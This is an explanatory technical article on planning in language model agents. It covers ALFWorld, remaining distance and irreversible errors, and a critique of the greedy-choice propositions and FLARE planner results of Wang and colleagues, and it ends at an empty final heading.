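# Planning and reasoning in language model agents: early commitments, irreversible actions and recovery from mistakes

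## Basic concepts of agents, plans and mistakes

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. It issues a command, reads the result and issues another command, repeating this until it finishes or runs out of steps. Such agents search the web, repair software and buy goods online. In any of these tasks, an early action can determine how much work remains, and sometimes whether the task can still be completed.

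An agent writes a passage of reasoning before most of its actions. The passage often reads like a plan, but whether it is one is disputed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that an agent that reasons step by step picks whichever action looks best at the moment, whereas a planner judges an action by its consequences. This leaves open whether step-by-step reasoning amounts to planning, and what happens to an agent after an early mistake. A small kitchen task is enough to explain most of the terms needed to discuss both questions.

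### The agent loop

*SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must find an egg, heat it and put it on the dining table. The agent starts at a countertop with no egg on it. It writes that it should check another countertop and gives the command to go to countertop 3. It then receives a list of the objects there, including an egg. The agent writes that it sees the egg and should take it, takes it, walks to the microwave, heats the egg, walks to the dining table and puts it down. Each round consists of an observation, written reasoning, an action and a new observation.

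*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats a written thought as an action that has no effect on the environment. The thought only adds text to the context, the running record of observations, thoughts and actions from which the model produces its next output. It can therefore affect the environment only through later actions.

Real runs are less tidy. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on such tasks by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), and they reproduce one of its runs in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. The task was the same except that the egg had to go on a countertop instead of a table. The agent went to the fridge first, reasoning that people commonly keep eggs there. At the closed door, it wrote something very like a plan, which was to take the egg and heat it if there was one inside, and otherwise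 to try the cabinets, the countertop and the garbage can. There was no egg in the fridge, but there were three on the second countertop.

Later, while already holding the egg, the agent wrote that the egg was on the countertop, but it still correctly heated the egg in the microwave. Its text mentions future actions and alternatives, as a planner's notes would, but the false statement did not lead to a wrong action. We can't tell from the transcript whether the agent ever compared where different first actions would lead.

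### ALFWorld

The kitchen belongs to ALFWorld, a simulated household in text. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it by turning scenes from an existing three-dimensional household simulator into text games. Its six types of task are to put an object somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, put two objects somewhere, and clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere. It has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets, one with 140 tasks in rooms familiar from training but with the objects rearranged, and another with 134 tasks in new rooms.

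An agent in ALFWorld starts with a list of the furniture but doesn't know what is in the drawers, and it learns more only through its own actions. A failed command returns only "Nothing happens". The program itself keeps an exact list of facts that the agent doesn't see, such as that the agent is at the microwave, a mug is inside it and the door is closed. Opening the door changes "closed" to "open" in that list. This makes ALFWorld useful for studying mistakes, because another program can read the facts and compute the shortest route to the goal from any point in a run.

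This test is no longer hard for large models. Jung and Jung tested models from 2024 with a method that has the agent check its position against a list of sub-goals. GPT-4o completed 90.3% of the 134 tasks, GPT-4o-mini 72.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 50.7%. Small models still fail often enough for researchers to have plenty of errors to examine.

### Notation

The symbols below follow Wang and colleagues for the most part, with the standard symbol *Q* added for action value.

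| Term | Notation | In the egg task |
|---|---|---|
| State | *s* | where everything is, and what the agent holds |
| Action | *a* ∈ *A*(*s*) | one of the commands open to the agent in *s* |
| Transition | *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | after "take egg", the egg is in the agent's hand |
| Trajectory | τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, …) | one whole run |
| Horizon | *H* | six steps needed, 50 allowed |
| Return | *R*(τ) = Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), for *t* from 0 to *H* − 1 | 10 for success, 0 for failure |
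| Policy | *a* = π(*s*) | the rule that turns a situation into an action |
| Action value | *Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected return after taking *a* in *s* | 10, if success is certain from there |

The limit of 50 steps and the reward of 10 come from Feng and colleagues; other experiments use their own values. The table simplifies by having the policy act on the state, but an agent in ALFWorld does not know the state, since it cannot see through a fridge door. It acts on the context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation.

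### Four ways of choosing an action

Suppose the model scores each possible first move by how likely an egg seems to be there, giving 0.5 to the fridge, 0.3 to countertop 1 and 0.2 to countertop 2. These numbers are step scores. Unlike an action value, a step score may be unrelated to what happens later.

Greedy choice takes the action with the highest step score, here the fridge, and then does the same again from wherever that leads.

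Beam search keeps several partial sequences at a time. With a beam width of two, it keeps the fridge and countertop 1 and drops the other options, including countertop 2. It then extends both sequences by every possible next action, adds up the scores and again keeps the best two. Dropping countertop 2 does little harm in this kitchen, because the agent can still walk there on its second move. But when the outcome depends entirely on the first move, beam search may drop the right one before the agent sees any result.

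Jung and Jung tried this on whole plans instead of single actions. Their beam search built a list of four sub-goals. At each stage, the model wrote three continuations of each partial list and graded its own drafts, and the search kept the best two. This could take 42 model calls per task, compared with one for a planner that wrote a single list. The single-list planner did better on ALFWorld with all three models, by 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points. The model graded its drafts before the agent had seen the result of any action, so the extra drafts added no new information about the kitchen.

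With lookahead, the agent simulates what would follow from each candidate action and picks the one with the best simulated outcome. Unlike greedy choice, this requires a model of the environment, which can be a copy of the game, a learned simulator, or the language model's own prediction of what the fridge contains. The simulation must also look far enough ahead. The egg task gives a reward only at the end, so a simulation that stops after two steps returns zero for every first move unless it includes some estimate of progress. Simulating every possible sequence is impractical. The kitchen in the run by Feng and colleagues lists 36 places to go, and with 36 options at every step there are about 2.2 billion sequences of six actions.

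Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, spends a limited number of simulations where they seem most useful. It grows a tree of possible futures from the current state, and each pass goes like this:

1. Walk down the tree, favouring branches that have done well so far but also giving some visits to branches with few trials.
2. At the edge of the tree, add a new action.
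3. Estimate how the task would turn out from there, often by playing it to the end.
4. Carry the result back up the path and update the average of every action along it.

The fourth step is value propagation, in which a failure five moves ahead lowers the estimate of the move that led towards it. Greedy choice does not do this, and neither does beam search when it ranks sequences by step scores alone. When the budget runs out, the agent takes whichever first action has the best record.

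### Chain of thought, ReAct and Reflexion

Three ways of prompting a model are common in the literature on agents. One is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps in ordinary language before its final answer, without interacting with an environment. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it mostly on arithmetic and commonsense questions.

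ReAct puts such reasoning inside the agent loop, alternating thoughts with actions so that each thought can respond to the results of earlier actions. On ALFWorld, with Google's PaLM-540B and the best of six prompts, Yao and colleagues reported 71% success with thoughts and 45% without. The cause of that gap is in doubt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the solved examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, disrupt it. The ALFWorld prompts did contain solved tasks of the same type as the test task, which gives the objection some support. The objection applies less to agents like the one trained by Feng and colleagues, whose prompt template contains no solved examples.

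*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent a memory of its failures. After an unsuccessful attempt, the agent writes a note on what went wrong, keeps its last few notes and starts the task again. Combined with ReAct on GPT-3, this method solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over a series of 12 trials. Without the notes, a common failure was that the agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up, and could not retrace its steps to find the mistake. The experimenters reset the household between attempts, so the agent never had to undo the effects of a failed attempt, and the result does not measure recovery within a run.

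### Remaining distance and kinds of error

To judge how bad a mistake is, we need to measure how far the agent still has to go. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines *L*(*s*) as the smallest number of turns needed to complete the task from state *s*, with *L*(*s*) = ∞ if the task can no longer be completed. We call *L* the remaining distance.

In the kitchen of Feng and colleagues the shortest solution has six actions: go to countertop 2, take an egg, go to the microwave, heat the egg, go to a countertop, put it down. The agent took ten. Counting the shortest route afresh after each action gives this:

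| Action | *L* afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 6 |
| 1. go to the fridge | 6 |
| 2. open the fridge | 6 |
| 3. go to countertop 1 | 6 |
| 4. go to countertop 2 | 5 |
| 5. take an egg | 4 |
| 6. go to the microwave | 3 |
| 7. open the microwave | 3 |
| 8. heat the egg | 2 |
| 9. go to countertop 1 | 1 |
| 10. put the egg down | 0 |

Six actions brought the goal one step closer, and the other four were harmless steps that left the distance unchanged. Opening the microwave was superfluous, since the game heats an egg with the door closed. The trip to the fridge was sensible, because it ruled out one place the eggs could have been. *L* is calculated from the full state, including everything the agent cannot see, so it does not count gaining information as progress. ALFWorld lets the agent walk anywhere in one move, but in a building with long corridors, looking in the wrong wing would raise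 *L* even if the agent had good reasons to look there.

A recoverable error raises *L* but leaves it finite. Countertop 2 also had a tomato on it. If the agent had picked that up instead of an egg, *L* would have risen from 5 to 6, because the agent can carry only one object and would first have to put the tomato back. Carrying the tomato to the microwave would then have raised *L* to 7. In a similar run that He and colleagues describe from another kitchen, an untrained Qwen3-8B took a tomato, put it in the microwave and never found the egg. They call any action that raises *L* a pivotal mistake, whether or not the agent can still recover.

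An irreversible error makes *L* infinite. ALFWorld has no command that breaks objects, but suppose the agent could drop and break the egg just after picking it up. If there were two more eggs on the countertop, *L* would rise from 4 to 5, and the error would be recoverable. If that were the only egg in the house, *L* would rise from 4 to ∞.

Runs can also fail without any rise in *L*. In *Asking Before Acting* (2023), a ReAct agent told to put a hot egg on the dining table goes back and forth between two countertops from its 13th logged action to its 49th. Each trip is harmless by itself, but together they use up the horizon. An agent with five steps left and a remaining distance of six has failed, even though *L* is finite. Conversely, *L* can rise without any change in the return. If the reward is 10 for success and nothing otherwise, an agent that makes the tomato error but plays perfectly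 afterwards still gets the full 10, as long as enough steps remain, although *L* rises as soon as it makes the error.

### Two senses of "irreversible"

The dropped egg shows that an action can be recoverable as far as the task goes and still have a permanent effect on the world. With two eggs left, the task is still solvable, but the first egg stays broken. An action can also make a task unsolvable without having a lasting effect on the world. In WebShop, a simulated online store that researchers use to test agents, buying the wrong shirt ends the run, so the agent can no longer complete the task. But, as Yao and colleagues point out, the agent cannot really buy anything, so nobody loses money. In a real shop, an agent that orders the wrong shirt and then the right one has completed its task, but its user may have to pay for both. *L* measures solvability and does not account for lasting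 effects.

Some authors use "irreversible" more loosely. Wang and colleagues call errors "effectively irreversible", meaning that the agents in their experiments rarely recovered from them. *L* could still be finite for such errors, because there may have been a way back that the agents did not take.

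## A formal model of reasoning as choosing the best-looking next action

Wang and colleagues support their claim about reasoning and planning with a small mathematical model and four propositions. Each proof uses an environment simple enough to work through by hand. The proofs are correct, apart from a small error in counting steps. Their implications for language models are less clear, because they depend on an assumption about what a step score contains.

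### The environment and the greedy policy

The environment is deterministic and the agent sees the whole state, so no egg can hide behind a fridge door. The model keeps the reward *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) separate from the step score *u*(*s*, *a*). The step-wise greedy policy is

π(*s*) = the action *a* in *A*(*s*) with the highest *u*(*s*, *a*).

Wang and colleagues say that chain of thought, ReAct and Reflexion all fit this definition. An agent using any of them reasons about its current situation, chooses an action and moves on. In their view, even long reasoning produces only a local preference among the actions currently available.

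The model describes greedy choice between whole actions, which differs from greedy choice between the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model strings together to produce an action. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) defines greedy decoding as emitting the most probable next token every time. Suppose a model gives "go to fridge" a probability of 0.40, "go to countertop 1" 0.35 and "go to countertop 2" 0.25. After "go to", "countertop" has a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding produces "go to countertop 1", even though "go to fridge" is the most probable command. An agent could also pick every token greedily and still write out a careful comparison of consequences before it names an action.

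### A reward behind the lower-scored action

According to Proposition 3.1, a greedy policy can get a return of zero where a return of *M* is possible, for any *M* above zero and any horizon of at least two steps.

The proof uses an agent facing two doors. The left door has a step score of 0.6 and the right door 0.4. Going through either door gives no reward, and the door locks behind the agent. Each room has a single exit. Taking the exit gives a reward of 0 in the left room and *M* = 10 in the right room. Any remaining steps give no reward.

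The greedy agent goes left and earns 0 + 0 = 0, while an agent that goes right earns 0 + 10 = 10. The scores do not depend on the prize *M*, so raising *M* from 10 to 1,000 does not change the greedy choice but raises the loss to 1,000. This completes the proof.

The loss is unlimited only because the model allows rewards of any size. In the egg task, where the reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, no policy can lose more than 10.

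Because the door locks behind the agent, going left makes the remaining distance infinite, so the error is irreversible in the strict sense. If the door stayed unlocked, an agent whose policy depended only on the state could walk back, see the same two scores and go left again, repeatedly. A language model agent has its first attempt in its context and might score the left door lower the second time. The formal model leaves out this kind of memory.

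### Decoys and beam search

Proposition 3.2 extends the result to beam search. Suppose a beam of width two faces four doors. Three are decoys with a step score of 1 each, and the fourth has a step score of 0 but leads to a prize of 10. After one step, the beam keeps the two sequences with the highest totals. Both are decoys, so the search loses the good door and its return is 0. For a beam of width *B*, the proof uses *B* + 1 decoys, although *B* would be enough to fill the beam. Wang and colleagues use a default width of eight in their experiments, so in a kitchen with 36 places to go, eight overrated places would be enough to exclude the right one.

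A wider beam would not help in this example. A beam of width four keeps all four doors, but every later score is 0 by construction, so the final totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the search still picks a decoy. The prize's reward of 10 doesn't affect the choice because the search adds up step scores rather than rewards. If it added up rewards, the same beam would find the prize on the second step.

The paper does not consistently distinguish *r* from *u*. Its description of the experiments uses *r* as the score in both the greedy policy and beam search, but the proofs require *r* and *u* to be separate. In the first example, neither door gives an immediate reward, so a policy that used immediate reward would rank them equally. Adding a reward of 1 for entering the left door would fix the example. Immediate reward would then favour that door, and the agent would lose 9 instead of 10.

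### Looking one step further

Proposition 3.3 gives the positive result. A lookahead policy adds up the rewards that follow each door:

- left: 0 + 0 = 0
- right: 0 + 10 = 10

An agent that looks ahead goes right and earns the full return. Lookahead can therefore beat, by any margin, both greedy choice and beam search that ranks by step scores.

The slip in counting occurs here. The proof calls this a lookahead of *k* = 1, meaning the reward of the action itself plus one more. The paper's appendix defines a lookahead of depth *k* by

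*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = the largest possible sum of the first *k* rewards, starting with action *a*.

When *k* = 1, this sum contains only the immediate reward, so both doors have a value of 0. The appendix breaks ties by step score, so the agent goes left. The two-door example therefore needs *k* = 2 under the appendix's definition.

The two results contradict each other if read literally. For *k* = 1 and *H* = 3, the appendix constructs a case in which the lookahead policy misses a reward on the second step, but in the proof of Proposition 3.3 the policy finds a reward on that step. Relabelling *k* in either place removes the contradiction. From here on, *k* is the number of rewards counted.

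### Rewards just out of sight

Proposition B.1, in the appendix, shows that a limited lookahead has its own blind spot. Let *R*ₘₐₓ be the size of the largest reward available in one step. For any depth *k* from 1 to *H* − 1, there is an environment in which the lookahead policy falls short of the best return by at least

*R*ₘₐₓ × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

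For *H* = 21, *k* = 3 and *R*ₘₐₓ = 1, the formula gives 20/4 = 5. The environment is a row of five forks. At each fork the agent chooses between two corridors, each four steps long, and both lead to the next fork. The four steps give rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1 in the good corridor and 0, 0, 0, 0 in the decoy. A three-step lookahead totals 0 for both corridors, and the step score breaks the tie in favour of the decoy. The agent therefore takes the decoy at all five forks and finishes with a total reward of 0. The best policy takes the good corridor each time and finishes with 5, using 20 of its 21 steps.

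The general proof is the same with corridors of *k* + 1 steps, so that the reward always lies one step beyond what the agent can see. For *H* = 21 and *R*ₘₐₓ = 1, different depths give these losses:

| Lookahead depth *k* | Corridor length | Loss given by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 21 | 0 |

Each row describes a different environment. An agent that looked four steps ahead would collect all five rewards in the environment built for *k* = 3. The last row shows that the bound is slightly loose, because an agent that looked 20 steps ahead could still miss a reward on step 21.

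Wang and colleagues write that early commitments are "systematically amplified over time". None of the four proofs establishes this, so the case for it has to come from the paper's experiments. In the two-door example, the loss is *M* whether the run lasts 2 steps or 200. In the row of forks, the loss grows with the horizon, but only because the agent repeats one mistake five times. The decoy corridor leads to the same next fork as the good one, so each mistake adds 1 to the loss and leaves the agent no worse placed for the next choice. A proof of amplification would need an environment in which one error makes later errors more likely or more damaging.

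### When the score equals the action value

In the constructions that defeat greedy choice, the step score is free to take any value, and the proofs choose values that mislead. Suppose instead that the score equals the optimal action value, which in a deterministic environment satisfies

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + the highest *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′) available in the next state *s*′.

The left door now scores 0 and the right door 10. At the first fork the good corridor scores 5 and the decoy 4, because an agent that takes the decoy can still collect the other four rewards. At the second fork the scores are 4 and 3, and so on. A greedy agent picks correctly every time without simulating anything.

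This holds in general. Write *V*\*(*s*) for the highest action value in state *s*, which is the best return still attainable from there. (The state has to include the number of steps left.) When the agent takes the action with the highest *Q*\*, it follows that

*V*\*(*s*ₜ) = *r*ₜ + *V*\*(*s*ₜ₊₁).

When we add up these equations over the whole run, every *V*\* between the first and the last cancels because it appears once on each side. *V*\* is zero at the end, so the rewards sum to *V*\*(*s*₀), the highest total any policy can achieve.

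Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step does no harm if the scores are right, so the propositions are results about misleading scores.

The scores need not be exactly right. Suppose every score is within ε of the true action value. At worst, the agent overrates the action it takes by ε and underrates the best one by ε, so a single choice loses at most 2ε. Over *H* steps the loss is at most 2ε*H*. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.4 for a task of 2 steps and 4.2 for a task of 21, so a long task can require much more accurate scores than a short one. This seems a better argument for worrying about long horizons than Proposition 3.1, which does not depend on the horizon.

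### Whether a language model's scores can contain the future

The objection would matter little if language models could not have such scores. They can in principle, as Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove. They treat writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text. A model that scores next tokens can then match any model that scores complete texts, provided its token scores have the form

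*q*(*s*, *y*) = *r*(*s*, *y*) + *V*(*s* ⊕ *y*), with *V*(*s*) = log Σ exp *q*(*s*, *y*′),

where *s* ⊕ *y* is the text after adding token *y*, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens *y*′. At the final token the *V* term drops out. The equation resembles the one for *Q*\*, with a "soft" maximum in place of the ordinary one, and *V* sums up the worth of every possible continuation.

For the two doors with a prize of 2, the formula gives the left door a score of 0 and the right door a score of 2. A model that samples in proportion to exp *q* then goes right 88% of the time, or 99.995% of the time if the prize is 10.

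The soft maximum can still mislead a greedy chooser, because many poor continuations can outweigh one good one. Suppose one token leads to 1,000 continuations worth 0 each, and another leads to a single continuation worth 5. The first has a soft value of log 1,000, about 6.9, and the second has a soft value of 5. A greedy chooser picks the first token, although the second leads to the best outcome. Doubling all the rewards reverses the choice, because the second token's soft value rises to 10 while the first's stays at 6.9.

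Such scores are much harder to obtain than to prove to exist. Computing them directly from *r* takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ordinary next-token training avoids this computation, and Blondel and colleagues prove that its theoretical optimum already contains the right scores. They checked this on synthetic models small enough for exact calculation. Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued in 2024 that next-token training is inherently myopic. Blondel and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the difficulty of reaching the optimum, since a single function must both judge the next token and estimate everything that could come after it. They also prove that the gap between the ideal distribution over texts and the model's own is at most 2*T* times the largest score error, where *T* is the maximum length. Like 2ε*H*, this bound grows in proportion to the number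 of steps.

Which future the scores describe also depends on how the model was trained. A model trained only to predict text learns what tends to come next in text, and the most likely continuation of an agent's log may well be a failed run. Training on outcomes can change this. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) analyses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The paper shows that this training fits the model's raw token scores to the total future reward that the preferences imply.

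Rafailov and colleagues add that the scores of any language model are optimal action values for some reward function, but that function need not match the task. In the two-door example, the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are the correct values if the agent gets a reward of 0.6 for entering the left room, 0.4 for entering the right one and nothing afterwards. On this reading, the greedy agent chooses optimally, but for the wrong reward. Whether a real model does better depends on how closely training has tied its scores to success in the task.

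Reinforcement learning pushes in that direction. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns zero reward to every token except the one that ends the response, so anything the model learns about an early token must come from how the whole response turned out. However, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports that language models estimate the value of an unfinished text much more accurately when they also see privileged information, including other attempts and their rewards. These estimates help with training and are separate from the scores a model uses to pick its next token, but the size of the improvement suggests that language models do not easily predict how a response will turn out from the unfinished text alone.

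For some problems, no amount of training is enough. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) consider texts that are easy to check when complete but hard to write symbol by symbol. An example is a logical formula followed by a true or false value for each of its variables. It is easy to check whether the values satisfy the formula, but to score the first value correctly before writing it, a model must determine whether any satisfying assignment starts that way, which can amount to solving the formula. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, Lin and colleagues prove that no next-symbol model can do this at every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Models that work through hidden intermediate steps avoid this limit, but the probability of a given text becomes hard to compute.

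For hard enough tasks, a score computed in one pass cannot account for all the later consequences of an action, so an agent needs more computation before it acts. It can use tree search for this, and writing out a chain of reasoning may also work.

### Written reasoning as simulation

In Wang and colleagues' model, *u* depends only on the state and the action. A language model agent, however, acts on its context, which includes whatever it has just written. Suppose it writes, in front of the two doors, that the left room's exit gives no reward and the right room's exit gives a reward of 10. It has then done the same calculation as the proof of Proposition 3.3. It still takes the action with the highest score, but the score now reflects a lookahead.

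Planners also end by choosing the best-looking action. FLARE, the planner that Wang and colleagues propose, simulates futures, averages the results and takes the action with the highest average. FLARE is therefore greedy too, if "greedy" means taking the highest-scoring action. If the word means ignoring consequences, then calling chain of thought greedy is a hypothesis about what models do when they reason. The propositions cannot confirm this hypothesis, which has to be tested with experiments on written traces and on models' internal states.

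The paper's distinction between choosing step by step and planning ahead is not always clear. Tree of Thoughts is a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and can backtrack from bad ones. The paper's survey of earlier work groups it with methods that choose step by step using local heuristics, but the appendix lists it under Monte Carlo tree search. The paper also describes one agent, trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts, as having partial lookahead and partial value propagation.

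### What the lookahead policy knows

A simulation written in words is a prediction and may be wrong. The lookahead policy in Proposition 3.3 doesn't have this problem because the proof assumes access to the true transitions and rewards. The greedy policy uses only the misleading scores, so the comparison changes both the decision rule and the information available to it.

To separate the two, we can give the lookahead policy a faulty simulator that predicts 4 from the left exit and 3 from the right. It still looks ahead, but it goes left and earns 0, like the greedy agent. We can also give the greedy agent a score that adds the true immediate reward to the best true reward after it. The greedy agent then goes right and earns 10.

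Lookahead helps when an agent can predict an action's consequences better than it can judge the action at a glance. In chess, the rules fix exactly where a piece can go, but even strong players misjudge positions. Lookahead also works well with software that the agent can copy and run. It is less useful for an agent shopping online if the agent has to imagine what lies behind a link. The agent then draws on the same knowledge that produced its first impression, so the simulation may repeat any mistake in that impression. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their approach assumes some way of evaluating futures at planning time, which may be noisy, resource-intensive or unavailable. They also note that they have not addressed random events or learning a model of the environment from experience.

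### Planning during training and planning during the task

Wang and colleagues respond to the point about reinforcement learning by calling such training offline planning. The agent learns from many complete runs and stores the results in its parameters. An online planner instead compares possible futures during the task, starting from its current state. Wang and colleagues argue that offline planning leaves the agent exposed to early irreversible errors, because during a task the trained agent generates and samples actions without explicitly revising earlier decisions.

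Online planning can help when the task differs from the training. Suppose an agent has practised choosing between two doors until its scores are correct, 0 for the left and 10 for the right. If someone then swaps the prizes, the agent still follows its stored scores, goes right and earns nothing. An online planner with an up-to-date map simulates both doors and goes left, with no new training. The trained agent might also adapt if it read about the swap in its context, but if its scores stayed wrong, nothing would correct them before it acted.

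The complaint about revision is weaker, because an online planner can't take back an irreversible action either. It can revise its estimates before it acts and the rest of its plan afterwards, but a greedy policy also commits to only one action at a time and chooses again after seeing the result. The paper's comparison lists a greedy policy trained by reinforcement learning as having the same receding-horizon commitment as FLARE. The online planner's advantages are lookahead and value propagation, which matter when the trained scores are wrong, since a policy with correct scores makes no early error that needs revising.

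An agent can also combine lookahead with learned value estimates. The lookahead policy in Proposition B.1 fails because it treats everything beyond depth *k* as worth zero. The combined policy adds an estimate of the value of the state where the simulation stops. At the first fork, with *k* = 3, correct estimates make the good corridor worth 0 + 0 + 0 + 5 and the decoy 0 + 0 + 0 + 4, so the agent takes the good corridor. By the same reasoning, it collects all five rewards without looking deeper. Its choices stay the same as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.5. Wang and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

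## Testing the model on knowledge graphs, and the FLARE planner

Only experiments can show whether real language models choose actions the way the greedy policy does. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as labelled links between things. For example, a link labelled "educated at" might run from a novelist to a university. To answer a question, an agent starts at the thing the question names and follows links until it reaches the answer.

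In an invented example, an agent is asked for the official language of the country where the novelist Ada Reyes went to university. The right path has three links. "Educated at" leads from Reyes to the University of Coimbra, "country" to Portugal, and "official language" to Portuguese. But Reyes also has links labelled "nationality" and "languages spoken", which lead to Spain and Spanish. Because the question is about a language, "languages spoken" looks like the best match, and an agent that follows it reaches the wrong answer.

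### The set-up

The questions came from three existing collections based on Freebase, a large graph of general facts. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) questions usually need two to four. GrailQA is more varied and includes questions that combine several relations. For each question, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a part of the graph that contained at least one path from the starting point to the answer, and the agent could see every link open to it. Missing data therefore can't explain a failed run.

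The agents ran inside two existing frameworks. In *Think-on-Graph* (2023), the model works in rounds. It looks at the labels of the links at the end of each current path and keeps the most promising ones, then looks at the things those links lead to and again keeps the best. Plan-on-Graph also splits the question into parts and can correct a path that has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues left the rest of each framework alone and changed only the rule for choosing the next action:

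- Greedy choice takes the action with the highest step score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total step scores.
- Lookahead follows each candidate two steps into the real graph, choosing the second step greedily, and adds up the step scores.
- FLARE runs a small tree search.

They tested four models, all from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

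### How FLARE chooses an action

FLARE stands for Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation. It is a version of Monte Carlo tree search in which language models do two of the jobs, proposing actions and grading the results. A decision goes like this:

1. The model proposes up to eight actions from the current state. FLARE ignores all others.
2. A simulation moves through the tree of possible futures. At each state it takes the action with the highest value of *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 1.4 × √(log *N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)). Here *Q* is the action's average grade so far, *N*(*s*) is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number that took the action. The square root is a bonus for actions with few trials.
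3. On reaching a state that is new to the tree, FLARE asks the model for up to eight actions there and adds them. No simulated path is longer than three actions.
4. FLARE compares the path with up to 200 that it has already graded. If one is similar enough (0.9 or more on the similarity scale), FLARE reuses its grade.
5. Otherwise a language model grades the whole path by comparing it with other candidates. The paper defines a path's return as a sum of rewards, but the implementation uses this grade instead.
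6. FLARE adds the grade to the average of every action on the path. This is the backward update.
7. After 16 simulations, the agent executes the first action with the highest average. It then starts again at step 1 from wherever that action led.

With eight options at each of three steps there are 512 possible paths, so 16 simulations cover about 3% of them at most.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose FLARE has run eight simulations from Ada Reyes, and the model proposed only three links:

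| First link | Step score | Simulations | Average grade | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| languages spoken | 0.6 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| nationality | 0.3 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| educated at | 0.1 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 1.61 |

The ninth simulation follows "educated at" because it has the highest total. It continues through Coimbra and Portugal to Portuguese, and the model grades the path 0.8. The average for "educated at" rises to (3 × 0.60 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.65, but its bonus shrinks, so its total drops to 1.58. The total for "nationality" has risen to 1.60, so the tenth simulation follows that relation.

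If later simulations turn out much like the earlier ones, the 16 simulations are divided into three for "languages spoken", four for "nationality" and nine for "educated at", with averages of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. The agent takes "educated at" and plans again from Coimbra. A greedy agent would have taken "languages spoken", which has the highest step score.

The grading model isn't given the answer, but its task is easier than the greedy policy's because it can compare a complete path with the question. The path to Portuguese contains a university and a country, as the question requires, and the path to Spanish contains neither. If the model still scored the wrong path higher, the backward update would carry that mistake to the first move. If the answer were four links away, every simulation would stop at least one link short of it, and the model would have to estimate whether an incomplete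 path was promising.

### Accuracy

FLARE had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of model, framework and question set. Averaged over the four models and two frameworks, the share of questions answered correctly was:

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

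On the knowledge graph tasks, a better way of choosing actions made up for a much smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth, on CWQ with Think-on-Graph, by 0.1 percentage points.

FLARE's gain over greedy choice was similar on all three datasets, at 12.0 points on CWQ, 11.7 on WebQSP and 11.3 on GrailQA. These figures give little support to Wang and colleagues' description of the gains as larger on more challenging datasets. FLARE removed 54% of the greedy policy's mistakes on WebQSP and 48% on GrailQA, but only 30% on CWQ, which was the hardest set for every method. One possible reason is that some CWQ questions need more links than FLARE simulates.

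The framework could matter more than the planner. With Llama-3.1-8B on CWQ, greedy choice scored 46.9% in Think-on-Graph and 65.8% in Plan-on-Graph. Adding FLARE to Think-on-Graph raised its score to 58.1%, still below that of Plan-on-Graph with greedy choice.

It is also hard to tell which part of FLARE explains its advantage over the lookahead rule. The two differ in at least three ways: FLARE simulates three steps instead of two, has a model grade whole paths instead of adding up step scores, and averages grades over many simulations. Wang and colleagues credit the averaging, which is FLARE's form of value propagation, but the comparison changes all three at once. The grading may matter just as much, because adding up misleading step scores gives a misleading total. On GrailQA with Think-on-Graph, the lookahead rule did slightly worse than beam search with all four models.

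### Myopic traps and early errors

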